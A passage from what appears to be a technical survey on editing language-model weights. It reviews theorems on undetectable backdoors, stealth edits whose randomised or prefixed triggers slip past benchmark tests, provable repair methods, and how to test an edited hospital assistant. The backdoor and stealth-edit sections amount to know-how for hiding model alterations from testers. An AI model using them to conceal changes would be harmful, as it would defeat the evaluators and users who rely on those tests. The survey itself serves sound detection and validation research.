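Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extend the result to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Their theorem also holds when the tester has the weights, but it assumes that the honest developer obfuscates the model before release, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. The tester then cannot distinguish the backdoored model from the obfuscated honest one. The theorem requires one-way functions, a strong form of obfuscation and a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking prompts. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical.

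*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies backdoors with randomly chosen triggers. It shows that defending a class of functions against them is exactly as hard as learning the class if computing time is unlimited. When time is limited, defence is in general easier than learning, but it is impossible if the class is rich enough to contain obfuscated programs.

The most recent extension needs no obfuscation. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a backdoor can be hidden in deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor's key lets its holder find very different inputs with unusually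 similar outputs. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, weights included, is about $\sqrt{m/n}$. If $m = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this is 0.1 (ignoring constant and logarithmic factors), so even a tester with unlimited computing time could correctly identify which kind of model they had only about 55% of the time. Today's language models don't meet these conditions because they don't start with a fixed random compression of their input.

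Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the earlier backdoor for random Fourier features. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger examples of misbehaviour than the key provides.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that one can sometimes neutralise a hidden alteration without detecting it. Whether this works depends on the structure of the correct answers. For example, suppose a model multiplies correctly except on a few rare inputs, and a user wants $37 \times 48$. The user can pick a large random number $r$, ask for $(37+r) \times 48$ and $r \times 48$, and subtract the second answer from the first. Neither question is likely to be one of the bad inputs. There is no obvious way to replace a factual question, such as what the capital of France is, with random questions whose answers combine to give the right one.

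### How selective can a weight edit be?

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, study weight edits that change a model's response to one chosen prompt. The edit takes effect only if a prompt's representation inside the model is close enough to that of the chosen prompt. For other prompts drawn at random, they prove that

$$\Pr[\text{edit activated}] \le 2^{-\frac12(1+n)}$$

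where $n$ is the intrinsic dimension of the prompts' representations. They define it as

$$n = -1-\log_2 \Pr\big[\langle x-y,\,y\rangle \ge \delta\big]$$

for two randomly drawn representations $x$ and $y$, with a threshold $\delta$ that depends on how strict the edit is. The dimension is high if a random representation is easy to separate from another. If $n = 19$, at most one random prompt in 1,024 activates the edit, and if $n = 39$, at most about one in a million does. They typically found the intrinsic dimension to be much lower than the number of components in a representation.

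A second theorem instead covers a fixed test prompt and a randomly chosen trigger, and gives the same kind of bound. An attacker who randomises the trigger can therefore make it very unlikely that any particular benchmark question will activate the edit. The trigger can also be an ordinary question preceded by an unrelated sentence. A test that asks the question alone would probably miss such an edit.

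These theorems limit how often the edit takes effect, but the edit can also do harm by accident, because it overwrites one of the layer's existing neurons. Sutton and colleagues made 1,000 single edits from each of two datasets to Llama 3 (8B), GPT-J and a smaller model called Mamba. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompts in the dataset activated the edits. Perplexity on other prompts rose slightly, which in later layers was mainly due to the loss of the overwritten neuron and in earlier layers to the edit itself. An average over other prompts could therefore detect the accidental damage, at least in the later layers, while almost entirely missing the deliberate change.

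### Do these results apply to accidental damage?

The theorems show that someone can design hidden differences, not that such differences are likely to arise without design. Kaneko gives a reason to think that cryptographic hiding rarely arises from training alone. If a backdoor's trigger rule influences training only through the labels on the training examples, the training procedure must have learned the rule from those examples. Anyone with access to the model and equally many labelled examples can then learn the rule by running the same procedure. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

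This doesn't directly cover ROME or AlphaEdit, which change the weights directly rather than through labelled examples. Changing the weights directly is one way an attacker can introduce cryptographic hiding. Kaneko also assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger, while someone looking for unknown damage has none.

A flaw can also be hidden without anyone designing it to be. Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem implies that even honestly trained networks of the kind they study contain pairs of inputs that produce unusually similar outputs, and that no efficient procedure can find these pairs. But users are unlikely to run into such inputs either. If ordinary requests regularly triggered a failure, a tester could find it by sampling enough of them, though they would still have to recognise the bad answer.

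Ordinary edits also leave much more evidence than a well-hidden backdoor does. Sutton and colleagues criticise ROME and MEMIT because each edit "pollutes the latent representation of every input", which makes it hard to guarantee that the model's overall performance won't suffer. But this partly helps someone looking for damage, because after a single ROME edit, an investigator with the weights from before and after can calculate how much of the change any text receives, without needing a secret key.

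Still, accidental damage can easily escape the tests people actually run. It may affect only rare facts, such as the names of chief executives that the edited OLMo-2 could no longer give. It may also depend on context, as in the Montesquieu example, where adding one sentence to the prompt revealed a large loss that barely showed with the question alone. An evaluator can't test every context, since combining 1,000 questions with 1,000 opening sentences already makes a million prompts.

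Tests of short tasks could also miss damage that matters in long ones. Suppose an edit raises a model's chance of making a fatal mistake at each step from 0.1% to 0.2%. A test of single steps would need about 23,000 of them to detect this reliably. But the model's chance of completing a 500-step task would fall from 61% to 37%, and about 75 such tasks would be enough to detect the loss. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and always fatal, which isn't true of real mistakes. An edit might also harm an ability that short tasks don't use, such as following an instruction given 50,000 tokens earlier.

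A tester with the right prompts and enough time would find all of this damage, so it is not undetectable in the sense of the theorems. But people who edit models often have neither the prompts nor the time.

### What the original weights add

An investigator who holds the original weights can rule out some kinds of hiding altogether. The theorems about testers who see the weights compare a backdoored model with other models that an honest trainer might have produced, so they don't show that an attacker can hide from someone who subtracts the altered weights from the originals. The subtraction can also show that only one matrix has changed, which a tester would otherwise have to assume.

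The original model can also substitute for an answer key. The investigator can run both models on any text, including long documents and tasks for which nobody has written solutions, and look more closely wherever they disagree. This greatly increases the number of possible tests, but the main theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues still applies, because it holds even when the tester can query the original.

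Models with different weights can behave identically. An MLP layer adds up the contributions of its entries, so swapping two entries, keys and values together, changes the weights but not the output. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that one can convert any network into another of similar size that gives the same output on every input but doesn't change when trained further by gradient descent.

Even if two models give different answers, the comparison alone can't show which answer is better. If the original model dates a bridge to 1932 and the edited one dates it to 1933, the investigator has to look up the bridge. The original may have been wrong, since developers usually edit a model because some of its answers were wrong. The investigator can often check both results when the task is a program or a calculation, and may find that two quite different programs both work. But competent readers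 may disagree about which of two summaries or pieces of advice is worse, and the investigator then has to decide what the model is supposed to be good at before calling the difference damage.

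## What evidence would justify trusting an edited model?

A clean test result is good evidence only if the test usually finds damage when there is some. Suppose a share $\pi$ of edits damage an ability, and a test finds a share $s$ of the damaged models but also raises a false alarm for a share $f$ of the undamaged ones. The chance that a model which passes is nevertheless damaged is

$$P(\text{damaged}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

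Suppose one edit in five damages the model, and a test wrongly flags 5% of undamaged models. If the test detects 30% of damaged models, a model that passes still has a 16% chance of being damaged. If it detects 95%, that chance falls to about 1%. No published study appears to have measured the detection rate for abilities lost through weight editing, so nobody can yet do this calculation with real numbers.

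### Measuring a test with planted damage

To measure $s$, researchers need models whose capability losses they already know. They could choose a few abilities, such as long division and recalling chemical formulas, and train a weight change that makes a model worse at one of them. This change should have the same rank as a real edit and affect the same matrix. Multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1 gives smaller losses, though not in exact proportion, so the researchers would measure each loss with a large test of that ability. They could then keep models whose scores had dropped by about 1, 3, 10 and 30 percentage points.

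A second team would receive each altered model with its original, without knowing which abilities were at risk or whether the model had lost any. The team would run every detection method with settings fixed in advance and count a detection only if the method identified the right ability. For each method, it would then plot the share of damaged models detected against the size of the loss. The curve for a broad benchmark would probably stay near the false-alarm rate, because losing one skill barely changes the average score.

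The first team can measure the false-alarm rate with control edits. For ROME, it could keep the key and replace the intended value change with a random vector of the same length. Control edits can also do real harm, so the team has to run its large tests on the control models too. An alarm about long division, for example, is false only if the large test finds no meaningful loss in long division. Comparing an unedited model with itself shows how many alarms come from random sampling alone.

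Twenty damaged models for each size of loss would be enough to plot a rough curve of detection rate against size of loss. If a method detected the damage in 16 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 56% to 94%. If it raised no alarms on 60 harmless control edits, we could say with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 5%, because $0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$. Testing four sizes of loss would therefore take 80 damaged models and 60 controls, or 140 in total, which seems affordable for a model with a few billion parameters.

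Planted damage may be easier to find than accidental damage. A correction trained to harm one ability pushes the model in one direction, while the side effects of a factual edit may be spread over many abilities. The first team should therefore also make several hundred ordinary edits, run its large tests on every edited model, and include the models that turn out to be damaged.

Researchers have done parts of this experiment. Pope and colleagues planted personas through the prompt, Delta-Crosscoder planted behaviours through further training, and MNEME tested its tool on knowledge that unlearning had removed. Anand compared edits with random changes of the same size. None of these studies both varied the size of a planted loss and ran competing methods blind, and no study of weight edits seems to have done so.

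Randomness in the editing procedure can also change a comparison. Singh compressed models with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Changing the sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. ROME also relies on samples of text, so an evaluator comparing the safety of two editing methods should repeat the edits with several samples.

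### Comparing the two models directly

Until such curves exist, an evaluator has to combine several kinds of evidence. Comparing the original and edited models question by question can show that the edited model is not worse by more than a declared margin on the kind of question tested. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions. Every question also needs an answer key, so the method only works for abilities that someone knows how to grade.

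The evaluator can also compute the correction's direct effect $\Delta x over a large, deliberately varied collection of text, including program code, tables and several languages. This takes one pass through the original model and shows which kinds of text the edit barely affects at the edited layer. An experiment with planted damage could set the threshold for "barely", for instance as the level of $\Delta x$ below which no model lost more than 3 points.

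Long multi-step tasks, such as repairing a program with many files, can expose small increases in the error rate that short questions miss. They are expensive to run and mark, so an evaluator may be able to afford only a few dozen. That is enough to notice a large drop in the share of tasks the model completes, but a failed task often doesn't show which step went wrong or why.

A limited release tests the edited model on real user requests. The developer can first run it in the background while users see only the original model's answers, then switch over a small share of users. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen requests and find no new serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below one in 1,000. This assumes that reviewers would recognise such an error and that future requests will resemble the ones they checked.

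Keeping the original weights makes it easy to withdraw an edit, although it can't undo harm to someone who has already acted on a wrong answer. Withdrawing one edit from the middle of a series is harder. The editing method computed each later edit on a model that included the earlier ones, so subtracting a single edit produces a combination of weights that nobody has tested.

### Relearning tests

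When an edited model fails at a task even with a clear prompt and worked examples, a relearning test trains it briefly on that task to find out whether the underlying ability survives. If training on a few examples restores performance, the edit probably suppressed the ability. If the model needs as much training as one that never had the ability, the edit probably destroyed most of the mechanism.

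To check whether an edited model still contains facts it seems to have lost, the evaluator should retrain it on half of those facts and test it on the other half. Suppose the model can no longer name the capitals of 100 countries. If retraining it on 50 of them lets it name the other 50 too, those must have come from the model, because the training data did not contain them. MEMENTO's evaluation used the same logic, with a set of vectors in place of retraining.

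Skills such as long division need a different control, because training can teach them from scratch. Suppose the original model solves 80% of a set of problems and the edited model solves 50%. After training on 20 examples, the edited model reaches 78%, while a similar model that never learned to divide stays near 5%. This would be strong evidence that the edit suppressed the skill. The evaluator should also train the original model on the same 20 examples, since they might just teach any model the expected answer format.

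Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because an edit could leave a mechanism intact and still make the model difficult to train. The test also requires access to the weights and a lost capability that someone has already identified. Developers can use the result to judge whether a little retraining is likely to repair the damage. If the edit was meant to erase private information, quick relearning means it has failed.

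### What provable repair proves

Proofs can cover more inputs than anyone could test, but most proofs about edited networks cover only a list of specific inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, start from inputs for which a network must give certain outputs. Changing a weight normally changes both which units switch on and the values they pass forward, which makes it very hard to compute the smallest change that produces the required outputs.

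The method separates the two effects by running two copies of the network side by side. One copy keeps the old weights and determines which units are on. The other computes the values, and only its weights are edited. For a given input, the output then changes linearly with the weights of any single edited layer, so a linear program can find the smallest change to that layer that meets every requirement, or prove that none exists.

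Their small example has one input $x$ and one output. The network gives −0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and −1 at $x = 1.5$, and the repair must bring these between −1 and −0.8 and between −0.2 and 0. If $\Delta_2$, $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_4$ are changes to three weights in the first layer, the new outputs are

$$N'(0.5) = -0.5 - 0.5\Delta_2, \qquad N'(1.5) = -1 - 1.5\Delta_2 + 1.5\Delta_3 + \Delta_4$$

The change with the smallest total absolute size is $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, $\Delta_3 \approx 1.13$ and $\Delta_4 = 0$, which gives exactly −0.8 and −0.2. But at $x = 1$, where the original network's output passes smoothly through −1, the repaired network's output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47. The proof is still correct because it covers only the listed inputs, and $x = 1$ was not one of them.

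The same thing happens in real networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier with 727,626 parameters so that it correctly labelled all 752 images on a list. Accuracy on about 500 ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points, even when they repaired the layer where the repair did the least harm.

The repair method can also prove statements about infinitely many inputs, as long as these lie on a line or a plane. For example, it repaired a digit classifier with 88,010 parameters so that it gave the right label at every point between a clean image and a foggy version of it. It also repaired an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 13,350 parameters on ten planes of inputs, and tests on 5,466 other points found no new errors. The intended safety rule covered a five-dimensional region, which the method couldn't handle. Later methods handle regions differently, but a region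 of input vectors doesn't correspond to anything as useful as "all paraphrases of this question".

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied provable repair to two text classifiers, BERT and DistilBERT. The repair had to produce correct labels for 47 to 108 misleadingly altered texts and leave the labels of 200 to 800 protected texts unchanged, and it succeeded every time. Of the other texts that the models had labelled correctly just before the repair, they mislabelled 7% to 16% afterwards. The net drop in accuracy would probably be smaller on an ordinary test, where the repair could also correct some wrong labels. Without the protected texts, accuracy fell almost to zero.

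WARP also proves that a repaired label won't change if the vector entering the repaired layer moves by less than a certain distance. In random trials, labels first changed at about 25 times that distance for DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times for BERT. The bound is therefore safe but very loose, even though the vector passes through only the repaired layer and the final classifier. A similar bound for a ROME edit would have to account for the disturbance passing through all the later layers of a language model, and would probably be too loose to use.

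### Proofs for language models that write text

Tao and Thakur (2025), in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, edited language models with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. They proved that the edited models' attributions were close to those of a larger model for 100 or 200 film-review sentences. Attributions measure how much each input word contributes to an answer. Close attributions do not guarantee correct answers, and Tao and Thakur say their method covers only a finite set of inputs.

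The latest work, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, guarantees something about the generated text itself, in five models from GPT-2 up to 3 billion parameters. Its aim is to stop toxic continuations of prompts that mention gender. The version with proofs edits the model's last matrix, which turns the final activation $h$ into a score for every possible next token. If $w'_a$ and $w'_b$ are the edited rows for an acceptable token and a toxic one, the repair requires

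$$(w'_a - w'_b)^{\top} h \ge 0.1$$

No non-linear operation follows this matrix, so the condition is linear in the weights and a solver can satisfy it exactly. Similar conditions keep the original model's most likely token ranked first at chosen positions in neutral text about subjects such as weather and geography.

The conditions compare the acceptable token with only a few listed toxic ones, so an unlisted token could still score highest. They also assume that $h$ stays fixed, but GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its output and its input vectors, so an editor must separate the two before changing the output matrix. A further check generates the whole continuation after each repair and accepts the repair if toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by no more than 0.02. With up to 15 repairs per prompt, this rule alone would allow a total rise of 0.3, although average toxicity fell by at least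 70% in every model.

Hsu and colleagues also tried a version based on AlphaEdit, which has no guarantee for individual tokens. The version with guarantees for listed positions disturbed the models slightly more elsewhere. It raised perplexity more than the AlphaEdit version in all five models, by 6% to 20% compared with 0.1% to 20%.

| Method | Largest model | What is proved | Inputs covered | Effect on other inputs |
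|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | 727,626 parameters | Correct label | 752 images | Accuracy down 5.3 points |
| WARP | BERT | Correct or unchanged label | Up to 908 texts | 7–16% of correct labels lost |
| Tao and Thakur | 1.7 billion parameters | Attributions close to a reference | Up to 200 sentences | Accuracy between 0.9 points lower and 2.3 higher |
| FORGE | 3 billion parameters | One token outranks listed others | Chosen positions in listed texts | Perplexity up 6–20% |

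A guarantee that covers only a list of answers can still be valuable. A developer could list several hundred answers that must never change, such as what to do when somebody stops breathing, and reject any edit that changes one of them. But the developer could also check those answers by running the edited model, so the main advantage of a solver is that it finds an edit that preserves every answer on the list, or shows that no edit of the chosen kind can.

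### Proofs based on how a model works

A different approach uses an explanation of a network's mechanism to prove something about its behavior across all inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this mainly on a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The model has $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running all of them proves its exact accuracy.

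A shorter proof uses the fact that the model pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. If the gap in attention between two numbers is always large enough, the proof can check pairs of numbers and skip most of the full sequences. The proof has to treat whatever the explanation leaves out as a worst-case error. These errors add up, so the shorter proofs guaranteed a lower accuracy. More faithful explanations gave better guarantees, but small errors with no apparent structure remained the main obstacle.

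No one has a comparably complete explanation of even a small general-purpose language model. Proving that an edited model agrees with its original might be easier than proving that it is accurate, because the two models share most of their weights and the proof needs no definition of a correct answer. The proof would still have to bound the correction's effect on every later layer.

### Leaving the original weights alone

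Editing methods can also leave the original weights unchanged and send selected inputs to an added memory. GRACE stores activations from edited prompts, each with a replacement. When a new input's activation is close enough to a stored one, GRACE substitutes the replacement. WISE copies one MLP matrix, trains the edits into the copy, and uses the copy for inputs that the two matrices would process very differently. Both methods use a rule, called a router, to decide which inputs go to the memory.

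If the router never selects the memory during a request, the answer is the same as before the edit, whatever ability the request requires. An evaluator can run a large sample of requests and count how many cause the router to select the memory. If the rate is 0.2%, at most 0.2% of the answers in the sample can have changed. This bound isn't available for ROME, because ROME changes the computation for almost every token.

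However, routers can miss paraphrases of an edited question and can also change answers to other questions. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on Llama 2 (7B) and Mistral-7B. After a single edit to Llama 2, GRACE gave the new answer to the edited question 97.2% of the time but to paraphrases only 0.13% of the time. It also changed about 13% of the answers to other questions about the same subject. WISE did much better after one edit, with 99.8% on the edited question, 85.5% on paraphrases and no changes to related answers. After 1,000 edits, it gave the new answer to 69.1% of edited questions and 61.6% of paraphrases, and it changed 7.5% of related answers.

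WISE also harmed general abilities after many edits. Liu and colleagues tested the edited models on arithmetic word problems, sentiment and simple inference. Llama 2's scores were unstable, and Mistral's clearly fell. If WISE works as designed, a problem sent to the original matrix gets the original answer, so the router must have sent many of these unrelated problems to the edited copy, unless the implementation was faulty. WISE also roughly halved a measure of fluency, but that test used the edited prompts, which are supposed to go to the edited copy, so it doesn't show harm to unrelated text.

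Liu and colleagues' own method replaces the activation for a subject when its name appears in the prompt. The edited model kept its general scores even after 10,000 edits. But arithmetic problems seldom mention the edited subjects, so that test would rarely have triggered a replacement. Arithmetic problems about the edited people and places would be a harder test. After 10,000 edits, Mistral gave unchanged answers to only 50.4% of other questions about the edited subjects.

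For a handful of edits, routed memory is easier to trust because an evaluator can concentrate on the inputs that activate it. With thousands of edits, the router becomes the main thing to test.

### Approving one edit for a medical assistant

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant based on an open model with eight billion parameters. When the hospital changes its first-choice antibiotic for simple bladder infections from trimethoprim to nitrofurantoin, a developer uses ROME to write the new fact into the model.

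The obvious test is to ask for the first-choice drug in many different ways and read the full answers. Some questions should describe patients with poor kidney function, for whom nitrofurantoin is generally unsuitable, because an edit that replaces one drug name with another may leave the model recommending the new drug with the old drug's exceptions. Since ROME's key depends mainly on the subject, the edit could also disturb what the model says about the symptoms of bladder infections. The evaluator should ask about those symptoms, kidney infections and infections in pregnancy, and also test the kinds of text that receive the largest share of the correction.

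How much evidence is enough depends on what the hospital wants to do with the model.

| Use | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff look up the first-choice drug and check the guideline | The model gives the new drug and its exceptions | Pharmacists mark full answers to 300 varied questions | Unusual combinations of conditions |
| The model drafts letters that a doctor signs | Letters are no worse than before, within a declared margin | Doctors compare pairs of letters without knowing which model wrote them | Errors that doctors overlook in both the test and daily work |
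| The model calculates doses | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 correct calculations become wrong | 3,000 problems that the original solves, with no new errors | Notes with unusual units or missing information |
| The model advises patients without review | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations contain a new serious error | About 300,000 reviewed conversations without one | Whether reviewers recognise every serious error |

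The second row would be much more convincing if the evaluator also included letters from a model whose ability to read kidney test results had been weakened on purpose. If the doctors noticed a loss of 10 points but not one of 3, their approval of the edited model would be evidence only against the larger loss.

With this evidence, the hospital could reasonably approve the first two uses, starting with a few departments and keeping the original model ready. It could also approve the third, though having the assistant call an ordinary dose calculator would remove most of the doubt with little extra work. It should not approve the fourth, because it could not collect enough conversations before release, and collecting them afterwards would expose patients to the errors it is trying to rule out.

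For a single guideline, the hospital can more simply leave the weights alone and put the current guideline in the prompt whenever someone asks about bladder infections. Staff can then read the text the model was given, and when the guideline changes next year, they only have to replace a paragraph. If the developer edits the weights again instead, the evaluator has to repeat the tests.
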